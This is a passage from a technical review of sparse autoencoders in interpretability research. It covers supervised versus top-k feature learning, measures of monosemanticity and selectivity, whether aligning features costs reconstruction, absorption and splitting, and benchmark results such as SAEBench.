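For each of the 26 concepts, the most informative feature in the guided autoencoder was the one reserved for that concept. The unsupervised autoencoder needed about 41 features on average to match its accuracy, and more than 750 for some concepts, such as usernames and telephone numbers. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.59 for the guided features and 0.18 for the unsupervised ones. This correlation equals $2Q - 1$, where $Q$ is feature quality, so these values correspond to a quality of about 80% and 59%.

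The labels clearly improved prediction but improved isolation much less. Subtracting half the local score from the accuracy gives the accuracy of the next-best feature, which is 0.71 to 0.72 in the guided autoencoder for each of the three kinds of concept. The unsupervised autoencoder's best features reach 0.69 to 0.71. Even without its reserved feature, then, the guided autoencoder has a feature that predicts the concept at least as well as the best one trained without labels. The conditioning loss added a good detector but did not remove the concept from the other features. This is plausible because the guided autoencoder has no decorrelation loss, which Härle and colleagues suggest as future work.

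The toxicity score improved least. The researchers suspect that toxicity is too broad for a single feature and would be easier to isolate as separate concepts, such as profanity and hate speech.

### Measuring selectivity

Prediction and FMS test a feature's selectivity only against the kinds of text in the labelled examples. A toxicity feature that also responded to recipes could get a perfect score on a test set without recipes.

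Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how much different concepts activate the same features. For each concept in a dataset, they took the 80 features with the highest average activation, then calculated the share of these features that all the concepts had in common. With four word classes as the concepts, the share was about 38% for the neurons of the language model Gemma 2 2B, about 18% for an autoencoder with 16,000 features, and lower still for one with 65,000.

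They also introduced a separability score, which compares the full distributions of a feature's activations under different concepts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. On descriptions of 14 kinds of things from the DBpedia collection, the score averaged 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.680 for the larger one.

A feature can have high separability without being selective. For example, a feature with an activation of about 1 on nouns, 5 on verbs and 10 on adjectives would separate the three perfectly while responding to all of them. The score is also at its maximum for any feature that is active for only one concept, even if the feature is active on only a single text. This may favour wide autoencoders with many rare features.

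All these measures need concept labels. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) point out that researchers still disagree about how to define monosemanticity, and propose a measure that doesn't need labels. It calculates how much the sets of active features overlap between pairs of inputs that activate the same feature. On top-k and BatchTopK autoencoders for images, features with high scores tended to respond to visibly similar pictures.

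However, this measure favours features that respond to nearly identical inputs over features that respond to a concept shared by otherwise different inputs. Suppose an autoencoder represents every template sentence with exactly three features, one each for the subject, verb and object. Two sentences about actors usually share only the subject-actor feature, out of five active in either sentence. The average overlap is about 0.26, even though the feature matches its concept perfectly.

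### Matching features to concepts after training

Because researchers match top-k features to concepts only after training, the scores of these features depend on how they search.

Zhang and McCoy measure the quality of each top-k feature for all 159 concepts on the training sentences. They assign the feature to the concept with the highest score, then measure its quality for that concept on separate test sentences. The separate sentences matter because the highest of 159 scores is partly luck. A typical subject appears in only about 39 of the 2,966 test sentences. If they used these sentences for both matching and scoring, a feature with random activations would score about 62%, compared with 50% on new sentences.

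The final score is an average over features rather than concepts, so it does not show whether every concept has a good feature. Suppose a top-k autoencoder with 1,024 features has a perfect feature for each of the 159 concepts, and its other 865 features have an average quality of 60%. It scores only 66%, although it contains everything the supervised autoencoder was trained to have. An autoencoder whose features all represented verbs perfectly would score 100% despite having no feature for any subject or object. Measuring how well every concept is represented requires choosing the best feature for each concept, as the decision trees of Härle and colleagues do.

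Labels can also influence which top-k autoencoder researchers evaluate. Zhang and McCoy trained theirs without labels. For each of their three language models, they trained many versions and used labels to select the one with the highest feature quality on a validation set. For the three embedding models, they chose by sparsity and reconstruction, which don't require labels.

### A test against human annotations

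Most of the scores so far come from sentences with simple, known concepts or from a small set of labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used much richer labels that people had given to photographs. One collection has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and the other has labels for 80 kinds of objects in everyday scenes. The researchers trained top-k, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, with between 128 and 4,096 features in each autoencoder. Matryoshka autoencoders learn nested sets of features.

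The evaluation searches for the feature that best matches each concept, counting a feature as active on an image whenever its activation is above zero. It scores each match by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images activating the feature that have the concept) and recall (the share of images with the concept that activate the feature). It also tests groups of up to three features. After choosing one feature, the program excludes the images with the concept that this feature already covers and looks for another that covers the rest. A group counts as active if any of its members is, so it can recover a concept that the autoencoder has split into special cases, such as striped breasts on different kinds of birds, but not one that requires two features to be active together.

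Groups of features consistently matched the labels better than single features did. However, all four types of autoencoder scored well below a linear probe trained on the same embeddings. The embeddings thus contained much more information about the labelled attributes than the matched features captured.

The search also inflated the scores. Even autoencoders with random weights matched the labels better as the number of features grew, because there were more candidates. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a random-weight autoencoder of the same size. After this correction, top-k autoencoders trained on CLIP embeddings of birds still improved up to 2,048 features, while BatchTopK peaked at 512 and Matryoshka at 256.

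A feature can match a concept because it responds to something that often appears with the concept. In a top-k autoencoder with 2,048 features, the feature matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis pictures, one of which showed no ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's breast is solid or spotted. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object had been removed from one picture. They checked whether the matched features switched on when an edit added their attribute and off when an edit removed it.

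For top-k autoencoders on CLIP embeddings of birds, matching improved with more features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger autoencoders had features that correlated with the labels in ordinary photographs but more often failed to follow the attribute when only that attribute changed. The decline in response to edits was smaller with DINOv2. Across the experiments, moderate numbers of features gave the best balance between matching and response to edits. With 1,024 features, the best values of k were 16 and 32.

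The edited pictures also test selectivity directly, since features matched to attributes that were not edited should not change. These features switched on or off in 21% of cases in the bird pictures and 12% in the scenes. A change in one case out of five is substantial when none was expected, although Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Some of the changes may come from imperfect edits. In a blind recheck of bird pairs that the automatic filter had accepted, reviewers rejected about 11%.

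The human labels have errors too. For "striped breast", one of the pictures that produced the strongest responses showed clear stripes but lacked the label, so a correct response counted as a mistake. The matched features for "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds in general, including some that were orange only underneath.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether the scores distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Their matching score and edit test did so on both collections. FMS, averaged over all features, did so on the everyday scenes but barely on the birds.

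## A direct comparison on six language and embedding models

Zhang and McCoy trained a top-k autoencoder and a supervised one on the same activation vectors from each of six models. Comparing the two was secondary to their main proposal, that one mathematical structure, the tensor product representation, explains why several interpretability methods work, including sparse autoencoders. The comparison is still useful here because it measures both reconstruction and feature quality on the same sentences.

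### Sentences, models and settings

The 29,645 template sentences cover every combination of subject, verb (see, help, visit, teach or call) and object, including odd ones such as "the actor will see the actor". Zhang and McCoy used 80% for training (23,717), 10% for validation (2,965) and 10% for testing (2,966). The test sentences are new combinations of concepts from the training set, where each subject and object occurs about 308 times and each verb about 4,700 times.

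Three of the models, ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, are embedding models, which are trained to represent a whole sentence in one vector. The autoencoders take that vector as input. The other three, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, are language models. For these, the autoencoders take the final layer's activation vector at the full stop, which only has to help the model predict what comes next.

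The supervised autoencoders all have the same 159 features. The top-k autoencoders vary, because Zhang and McCoy searched over many settings and kept one autoencoder per model:

| Model | Top-k features | k | Weight of the supervision loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT | 1,024 | 8 | 0.05 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 1,024 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 64 | 0.02 |
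| OLMo-2-13B | 2,048 | 128 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,024 | 128 | 0.02 |

The top-k autoencoders trained for 200 epochs and the supervised ones for 40. Instead of AuxK, Zhang and McCoy gave dead features new random weights at regular intervals, and found that doing this more often was essential to get features that match concepts. On test sentences, a fixed threshold replaced top-k selection, so the number of active features could differ from k.

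Zhang and McCoy describe the supervised activations as sparse but do not report how many features are active per sentence.

### Reconstruction and feature quality

The table includes a third kind of autoencoder, which they constructed from a tensor product representation.

| Model | R², top-k | R², supervised | R², constructed | Quality, top-k | Quality, supervised | Quality, constructed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
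| ModernBERT | 0.9803 | 0.9676 | 0.9289 | 72.52% | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.9889 | 0.9866 | 0.9679 | 92.63% | 97.26% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.9785 | 0.9648 | 0.9163 | 80.84% | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9710 | 0.9979 | 0.9932 | 94.11% | 99.78% | 94.92% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9843 | 0.9894 | 0.9822 | 93.97% | 99.85% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9897 | 0.9909 | 0.9846 | 97.94% | 99.45% | 99.92% |
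| Mean | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.962 | 88.7% | 99.3% | 98.9% |

The supervised autoencoders reconstruct slightly worse than the top-k ones on all three embedding models and slightly better on all three language models. The means are almost equal, but only because of Qwen3-8B, where the top-k autoencoder leaves 2.9% of the variance unexplained and the supervised one 0.2%. Without that model, the mean is 0.984 for top-k and 0.980 for supervised.

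The top-k result on Qwen3-8B may be unreliable. This autoencoder has the lowest R² of the six top-k autoencoders, even though it has the most features. Its learning rate was also about 200 times lower than for the other two language models, so it may not have finished training.

Another problem is that Zhang and McCoy chose the top-k autoencoder by its feature quality only on the language models, so a different run from the same search might have reconstructed better there. This difference in selection may be why the R² comparison reverses between the language and embedding models.

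The smallest differences in R², 0.0012 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.0023 for EmbeddingGemma, could easily be due to chance. Zhang and McCoy repeated the supervised training on the language models with three random seeds and got nearly the same R² each time, but report no repeats for top-k.

Feature quality is higher with supervision on every model, by 1.5 percentage points on GPT-OSS-20B and up to 27.5 on ModernBERT. The selection rule probably matters here too, since the top-k autoencoders average 82.0% on the embedding models and 95.3% on the language models, where they were selected for having the highest feature quality in their search. Zhang and McCoy expected top-k to score lower because its training includes no information about what the features should be. The supervised autoencoder trains on almost exactly the task that feature quality measures.

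The top-k scores also average over features rather than concepts. The 72.5% on ModernBERT could therefore come from an autoencoder with 159 perfect features, one for each concept, and 865 others averaging 67.5%. It could also come from an autoencoder with no good feature for most of the subjects and objects.

### The autoencoder built from words and positions

A tensor product representation gives each word a vector and each grammatical position another. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives the code for a pair, such as actor as subject, and a sentence is represented by the sum of its pairs' codes. Zhang and McCoy trained a tensor product encoder, which adds up the codes for a sentence's subject, verb and object and uses the sum to predict the activation vector. They then calculated an autoencoder from the encoder's weights, without further training, with one feature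 for each of the 159 concepts. Its mean R² is 0.96, not far below that of the autoencoders trained directly on reconstruction. This suggests that labelled features fit these data because each concept adds roughly the same vector to the activation whenever it appears, so a feature can match that vector's direction.

The evidence that each concept makes a constant contribution is much stronger for the embedding models than for the language models. The tensor product encoder receives only the three word-position pairs, so a given concept always adds the same vector to its prediction. On the embedding models, its predictions had an R² of 0.90 to 0.94. In a separate experiment with the same settings and slightly fewer sentences, the R² was 0.96 to 0.99, and Zhang and McCoy do not explain the difference. These higher values are all within 0.003 of the supervised autoencoder's R² on the same model,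 so constant contributions may account for nearly everything that the supervised features reproduce there.

On the language models, the encoder's R² was only 0.64 to 0.74. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because the vector at the full stop was not trained to represent the sentence. Yet the supervised and constructed autoencoders both reach at least 0.98 on these models. If the R² values are comparable, three on-or-off features cannot explain such a good reconstruction, so either the activations vary in strength from sentence to sentence or more than three features are active at once.

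Both are possible in the constructed autoencoder. Its score for a word in a given position is

$$s = f_\star \cdot \hat{f}_j$$

where $f_\star$ is the vector for that word and $\hat{f}_j$ is the word vector recovered from position $j$. If actor and dancer have similar vectors, the subject-dancer feature will also be active when the subject is an actor. Nothing in the construction limits the number of active features. A high R² on a language model therefore shows that 159 directions capture most of the variation, which is a weaker result than showing that each activation vector is a sum of three concepts.

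The encoder could also fit well if "actor" as subject and "actor" as object shared nothing, because it has 128 or 256 numbers for each of 82 words and four for each of three positions, enough to give all 159 concepts unrelated directions. To test for sharing, Zhang and McCoy removed all training sentences with any of seven nouns as subject or any of seven others as object. On the embedding models, the average R² was 0.951 for sentences with these missing combinations and 0.973 for ordinary test sentences, so what the encoder learned about a noun in one position carried over well to the other.

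*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a similar structure in a model trained on the board game Othello. The model combines vectors for squares with vectors for colours to represent the board. Models trained on natural sentences may be different. McCoy et al., in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations*, found that a bag of words, which ignores position, could largely approximate the representations of four such models.

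### What differs besides the labels

The top-k autoencoders enforce sparsity by keeping between 8 and 128 features per sentence during training, while the supervised ones rely only on a ReLU and a loss that favours three concepts. Since each sentence has exactly three labelled concepts, a top-k autoencoder with eight active features must use at least five for something else, such as a second copy of a concept or a property shared by several occupations. Zhang and McCoy did not try k = 3, as their searches started at k = 4 for the embedding models and k = 8 for the language models.

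The wrong number of active features can itself damage alignment. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on artificial data with 50 known properties, of which 11 were present on average. With an average of 11 active features, the autoencoder learned every property correctly. With 5, every feature mixed several properties. With 18, some features mixed properties, but many were correct.

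Values of k far above three could therefore have lowered the quality of Zhang and McCoy's top-k features. Their scores do not simply fall as k rises, since the best top-k score comes from k = 128 and the worst from k = 8, but the models and selection rules also differ. It is also unclear that three is the right number, because a model could represent facts that have no label, such as that violinists and drummers are both musicians.

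The sentences are also unusually well suited to supervision, because the labels specify everything that differs between them. Linear probes on ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-8B identified the subject, verb and object with 96.5% to 100% accuracy, so the supervised autoencoder only had to learn distinctions that a linear classifier can already make. Zhang and McCoy chose a fixed sentence structure so that they would know which concepts to expect. In ordinary text, 159 labels would miss most of the variation, and an autoencoder with no free features would probably reconstruct it badly.

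### A two-by-two experiment

Separating the effect of the labels from that of the sparsity rule would take four autoencoders per model, of which Zhang and McCoy trained two:

| | Without labels | With labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k selection | Trained | Missing |
| ReLU | Missing | Trained |

Let $Q$ be the feature quality or R² of an autoencoder, with T for top-k, R for ReLU, 1 for labels and 0 for no labels. The average effects of labels and of top-k selection are

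$$E_{\text{labels}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Q_{T1} - Q_{T0}) + (Q_{R1} - Q_{R0})\big]$$

$$E_{\text{top-k}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Q_{T1} - Q_{R1}) + (Q_{T0} - Q_{R0})\big]$$

The published comparison gives only $Q_{R1} - Q_{T0}$, which equals $E_{\text{labels}} - E_{\text{top-k}}$. For R², this difference averages about 0.001. Labels might have almost no effect on reconstruction, or they might lower R² by 0.01 while top-k selection lowers it by nearly the same amount. The existing data would look the same in both cases. Comparing $Q_{T1} - Q_{T0}$ with $Q_{R1} - Q_{R0}$ in the full experiment would also show whether labels help more under one sparsity rule than the other.

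For a fair test, all four autoencoders should have the same width, perhaps 1,024 features, with 159 reserved in the supervised versions. They also need the same average number of active features. Top-k selection sets this number during training, and in the ReLU versions the researcher can adjust the L1 penalty until it matches. The supervision loss should use the scores before top-k selection, so that unselected reserved features can still learn. All four versions should have the same training length, number of settings tried and rule for choosing among them, and each needs several random seeds.

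Scoring also needs to change so that surplus features cannot lower the result. For each concept, the researcher would choose the best feature on the training sentences and measure its quality on the test sentences. Repeating the experiment at k = 3, 8 and 32 would show how much the results depend on the number of active features.

Other studies have compared some of these pairs, but on different data and with different measures. Cassano and colleagues compared two top-k autoencoders at k = 32 on an image generator. They tested how well each one erased an object from generated images while leaving other objects and styles recognisable. These three accuracies averaged 82.3% for an existing autoencoder without labels and 91.5% for their supervised one. So labels can help under top-k selection, although the supervised version also added an L1 penalty.

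The supervision loss also matters. Cassano and colleagues tried a softmax cross-entropy over all features, much like Zhang and McCoy's loss. When they started from a trained autoencoder and used only object labels, the softmax loss scored 79.9%, below the version without labels, while their usual loss scored 85.6%. Training from scratch reversed the order, with 69.2% for softmax and 66.8% for the usual loss. Results for the missing combination of top-k and labels might therefore depend on the loss and the starting point.

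*AlignSAE* compares ReLU autoencoders trained with and without labels on GPT-2. On its two-step questions, swaps succeeded about four times as often with labels, but this measures control over the output rather than feature quality. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares ReLU and top-k autoencoders trained without labels at several widths and levels of sparsity, and checks their features against ten image classes and five review ratings.

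*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) held both k and the number of features fixed. The study used artificial data with 1,024 known properties, of which 32 or 64 were present at a time. Its supervised version learned to output the true properties directly, a much stronger form of supervision than an added label loss. The researchers then measured how well the features recovered from one artificial network could predict a second network that encoded the same properties. When the activation vectors were long enough to preserve the properties, the version without labels came close to the supervised one. However, they predicted the second network with linear regression, which can work just as well when each feature mixes several properties.

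## Whether aligning features costs reconstruction

In Zhang and McCoy's comparison, the supervised autoencoders reconstructed slightly worse than the top-k ones on embedding models and slightly better on language models. Many people would expect them to do worse on both kinds of model, because they are trained to match labels as well as reconstruct their input.

### The argument for a trade-off

The argument has three premises:

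1. Training on reconstruction alone finds the features with the lowest error for a given sparsity.
2. A supervision loss adds a constraint, because it favours features that follow the labels.
3. The best solution under a constraint cannot be better than the best solution without it.

It follows that an aligned autoencoder can at best equal an unaligned one. To make this precise, let $R(\theta)$ be the reconstruction error of an autoencoder with weights $\theta$, and let $S(\theta)$ be its supervision loss. Suppose that $\theta_0$ minimises $R$ alone and $\theta_\alpha$ minimises $R + \alpha S$. Then

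$$0 \le R(\theta_\alpha) - R(\theta_0) \le \alpha\,[S(\theta_0) - S(\theta_\alpha)]$$

The left side holds because no weights have a lower error than $\theta_0$. The right side holds because $\theta_\alpha$ has the lowest total, so the weighted supervision loss must fall by at least as much as the error rises. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02 and supervision lowers $S$ from 5.07, its value when all 159 scores are equal, to 1.12. The squared error can then rise by at most about 0.08. Whether that is a lot depends on the scale of the activation vectors.

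The proof requires two autoencoders with the same number of features, the same selection rule and the same number of active features per input. Training must also find the true minimum, and the error must be measured on the training data. In autoencoders that rely on a ReLU, supervision can change the number of active features, and extra active features usually lower the error. Zhang and McCoy compared autoencoders of different widths with different selection rules and measured R² on test sentences, so the inequality can't be used to predict which of theirs should reconstruct better.

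### When alignment can be free

Even when all the conditions hold, aligning features can leave the reconstruction error unchanged. If each concept in the template sentences added one fixed vector to the activation, three aligned features would reconstruct every sentence perfectly. Supervision would then only determine which of several equally good solutions is learned. Regardless of this assumption, which feature gets which concept does not affect the error, because the order of the features doesn't matter to the reconstruction.

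Spare features also help preserve reconstruction. Adding six reserved features to the best autoencoder trained without labels, one for each relation in *AlignSAE*, leaves its reconstruction unchanged if their decoder directions are zero. Their encoder rows can still detect the relations, and the supervision loss does not involve the decoder, so that loss can be as low as the encoder allows. With top-k selection, however, an active reserved feature takes one of the k places, so reconstruction worsens by at most as much as it would if k were reduced by the number of labelled concepts present.

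Such features would predict their concepts without isolating them, and isolating a concept is more likely to worsen reconstruction. Suppose the way GPT-2 represents a birth-city question varies with the city. One reserved direction cannot reproduce all of that variation. A free feature for people born in Chicago could help, but a decorrelation loss would penalise it because it would be active only on birth-city questions.

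Training rarely reaches the lowest possible reconstruction error. Labels can give a gradient to features that the reconstruction loss alone would leave dead, and can lead training to a solution with lower error. The autoencoder with the lowest training error also may not reconstruct new data best. Zhang and McCoy trained up to 4,096 features on 23,717 sentences, so some features could have fitted peculiarities of the training set.

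The choice of settings can also easily hide a small loss in reconstruction. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds penalties that use no labels to top-k autoencoders for image embeddings. In nearly every configuration, the penalties raised a monosemanticity score while R² stayed about the same. But the study chose the strength of each penalty to give the largest gain that kept reconstruction on par with the baseline. The result therefore shows that some improvement is possible with almost no loss in reconstruction, but not how much reconstruction would worsen with a larger improvement.

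### AlignSAE's errors at two layers

*AlignSAE* appears to directly measure how much aligning features worsens reconstruction. Its reconstruction error is 0.0000653 at GPT-2's layer 0, where the reserved features hardly follow the relations, and about 1,100 times as high (0.0742) at layer 6, where they follow the relations almost perfectly. *AlignSAE* attributes the higher error in middle layers to enforcing an interpretable structure.

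The two numbers cannot support this explanation, because both come from autoencoders trained with the supervision loss. They compare layers, not training with and without labels. The errors are also measured on raw activations, which have a different scale at each layer. If the vectors at layer 6 varied about 34 times as much as those at layer 0, the same R² at both layers would produce the whole difference in error. Such a difference in variation is plausible, because every question ends with the same question mark, and the layer-0 vector there is probably almost constant. A nearly constant vector is easy to reconstruct but contains little information about the relation, so low error and poor alignment would occur together even if aligning features did not worsen reconstruction.

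The appendices do not contain the missing comparison. Their test of the first training stage compares two supervised autoencoders. Yang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder of the same architecture without labels, but they report its swap success and Mutual Information Gap, not its reconstruction error. The scale of the error is also uncertain, because one appendix defines it as an average over the vector's 768 entries and another as a sum, which would be 768 times as large.

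Two other results suggest that aligning features does not make reconstruction much worse. The error at layer 6 was 0.083 with 91 reserved features on the FB15K relations, not much above the 0.0742 for six relations, although the data were different. GPT-2 also predicted held-out questions and answers better when the supervised reconstruction replaced the original vector. Neither result includes an unsupervised autoencoder for comparison.

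A simple experiment could measure how much reconstruction worsens under supervision. Researchers could take the autoencoder from the end of the first stage and train two copies for another 500 epochs at layer 6, one with all the losses and one with only the reconstruction and sparsity losses. They could then compare the copies' R² at equal numbers of active features.

### Absorption

The features that reconstruct best may not be the best features, in which case the trade-off would matter less. One reason they may not be is absorption, which can occur when one concept always accompanies another.

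Every cow is a mammal. Suppose that a network represents "mammal" with a direction $p$ and "cow" with a direction $c$, both of length 1 and at right angles. An input about some other mammal is $p$, and an input about a cow is $p + c$. An autoencoder can encode these inputs in two ways:

| | Separate features | Absorbed features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the mammal feature | $p$ | $p$ |
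| Direction of the cow feature | $c$ | $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Activations on another mammal | mammal 1, cow 0 | mammal 1, cow 0 |
| Activations on a cow | mammal 1, cow 1 | mammal 0, cow 1.41 |
| Active features on a cow | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

In the absorbed version, the cow feature reconstructs both concepts, and the mammal feature switches off for cows. An ordinary encoder can do this if the mammal feature's encoder row is $p - c$, which gives a score of 1 on other mammals and 0 on cows.

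Both versions reconstruct perfectly, but the absorbed one uses one fewer active feature on a cow. Its L1 penalty is lower because the activations add up to 1.41 instead of 2. With top-k selection, the freed slot can go to another feature that reduces the error. If k were 1, separate features would leave an error of 1 on every cow, and absorbed ones would leave none.

The mammal feature now means "mammal, except cow", which is hard to discover from the inputs that activate it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a feature for words starting with S is active on 95% of them and fails on an arbitrary 5%. Such a gap would barely lower feature quality. If cows are 5% of the mammals and the feature is never active on non-mammals, its quality for "mammal" is still 97.5%. Setting the feature to zero to remove the concept would change nothing for cows.

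A supervision loss with labels for both concepts would keep the mammal feature active on cows. When k is small, this alignment would improve the features but raise the reconstruction error, because of the extra active feature.

### Splitting and hedging

Splitting happens when a wider autoencoder replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Suppose violinists add $m + v$ to the activation vector and drummers add $m + d$, where $m$ stands for "musician" and the three directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If one feature must represent both occupations, its best direction is halfway between the two vectors, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each. With a separate feature for each occupation, the error is zero and each input still activates only one feature, but the autoencoder no longer has a single feature for musicians.

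Whether this is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. The violinist and drummer features may both be clear, but a label for "musician" would match neither well.

Hedging mixes concepts that tend to occur together, even if neither implies the other. It happens when the autoencoder has too few features, or too few active ones, to represent every concept separately. Suppose that concept B is present in 60% of the inputs with concept A and in 20% of the others, and that B's own feature can't be active when A's is. The decoder bias can add 0.2 of B's direction on every input. If A's feature adds only A's direction, the average squared error along B's direction is 0.40 on inputs with A. If it also adds 0.4 of B's direction, the error falls to 0.24, the lowest possible when the same amount of B is added on all of these inputs.

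A's feature now adds some of B even to inputs where B is absent. If B were less common with A than without it, the best guess would be negative, and A's feature would subtract some of B instead. These mixtures reduce the error because A is evidence about B, and a feature that stood only for A would lose that reduction.

### When k is too small

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data simpler than their 50-property dataset. It had five properties, with directions at right angles, and an average of two were present at a time. One property tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active features learned all five correctly. With an average of 1.8, its features for the other four properties each included some of that first property. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the features included a negative amount of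 it.

The autoencoder with 1.8 active features started from the correct solution, so poor initial weights cannot explain the result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when too few features are active, the correct solution is not a local minimum, because some small change that mixes properties always reduces the error. Gradient descent will tend to find that change.

On the 50-property dataset, where 11 properties are present on average, an autoencoder built by hand with the true directions in its encoder and decoder had a squared error of 4.88 when limited to an average of five active features. A trained autoencoder with the same limit had a lower error of 2.73, although its features were all mixtures. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore reject the autoencoder with the correct features.

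Training finds the correct features when k is 11, so the trade-off between correct features and reconstruction depends on k and can disappear when k matches the number of properties present. When k is lower, a supervision loss that led to correct features would have to raise the reconstruction error, but this would not necessarily make the supervised autoencoder a worse description of the network.

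The starting number of active features also affects what an autoencoder learns. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an average of 20 active features and lowered it to 11, the autoencoder learned the correct properties. When they started with 2 and raised it to 11, many features remained mixed. This is another reason to start with a large k and reduce it, as some researchers already do to prevent dead features.

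No one knows the true number of active features for a language model, and it probably differs between tokens. The researchers estimate it from the similarity between decoder directions, because features that mix the same properties have overlapping directions. In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at exactly 11 active features. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the layers they tested first, the similarity rose sharply below about 200 active features. Classifiers limited to a few features also predicted labelled properties best at around 200.

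Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. The estimate is rough. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity stayed low over a wide range, and at 750 active features some features seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. They recommend using the measure mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low.

### SAEBench

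These examples show that an autoencoder with worse features can score higher on reconstruction. To find out how often this happens in practice, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, then evaluated them with eight measures. The autoencoders cover seven designs, including ReLU, top-k, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with between 20 and 1,000 active at a time.

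| Measure | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and use the description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features predict a labelled concept |
| Absorption | Whether the main feature for a word's first letter fails on some words while other features take over |
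| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but leave others intact, such as the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether setting a few features to zero removes an unwanted signal, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
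| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether setting one concept's features to zero harms the detection of that concept alone |

The last two measures usually set 20 features to zero. This tests isolation more strictly than steering does, because steering can change an output even when the concept is spread over many other features.

Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Gated autoencoders recovered more of the model's performance than those trained with p-annealing, a variant of the L1 penalty, but p-annealing consistently led to less absorption. ReLU autoencoders had the worst reconstruction, but with about 65,000 features and more than 200 active, they were the best at predicting a concept from a single feature.

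The conflict between reconstruction and alignment was clearest in wider autoencoders. Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved both reconstruction and automated interpretability, but for most designs it also increased absorption and made unwanted signals harder to remove. Part of the reason could be that setting 20 features to zero affects a smaller share of a wide autoencoder, but removal still got worse with width when the researchers set more features to zero. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption are responsible.

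Reconstruction and usefulness sometimes improve together. Allowing more active features lowered reconstruction error, raised scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation, and reduced absorption. No single number of active features was best on every measure, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They go lower than the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour, partly because sparser features are often easier for people to interpret.

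None of the seven designs uses concept labels in training, so the benchmark does not measure whether supervision worsens reconstruction. Its labelled tests cover few concepts, and the sparse probing scores are too similar to distinguish the designs clearly. The results are good evidence against ranking autoencoders by reconstruction alone, but they do not establish which design is best for a given concept.

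### What the reconstruction leaves out

The residual also matters for some uses. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, used it to predict when an image classifier would be wrong. They compared a new image's residual with the residuals of correctly classified training images from the predicted class. The classifier was more likely to be wrong if the new residual was far from the others.

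The residuals came from two methods applied to the same classifier, ViT-B/16. One was a top-k autoencoder with 6,144 features and k = 32, and the other was principal component analysis (PCA), which describes every vector with the same directions, chosen to capture as much variance as possible. The autoencoder left 26.2% of the variance unexplained, and PCA with 256 directions left 27.8%. But the autoencoder's residuals predicted the classifier's errors less well. A wrong prediction was rated more suspicious than a correct one 72.6% of the time with the autoencoder and 76.6% of the time with PCA.

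Shin and Kim attribute this to top-k selection, which uses different features for different images. The residuals of two images from the same class may therefore lie in different directions and be hard to compare, whereas PCA always removes the same directions. Even within PCA, a smaller residual did not give a better score. Removing 512 directions must leave less variance than removing 256, but it scored only 74.7%.

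The test provides little evidence about whether the top-k features match concepts, because the score does not use their activations. But it shows that two reconstructions with nearly equal errors can discard different information, and that the one with the smaller error may be less useful for a particular task.

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka autoencoders accept slightly worse reconstruction in order to prevent absorption. They arrange the features in nested sets, like Russian dolls, and train each set to reconstruct the input without the features outside it:

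$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

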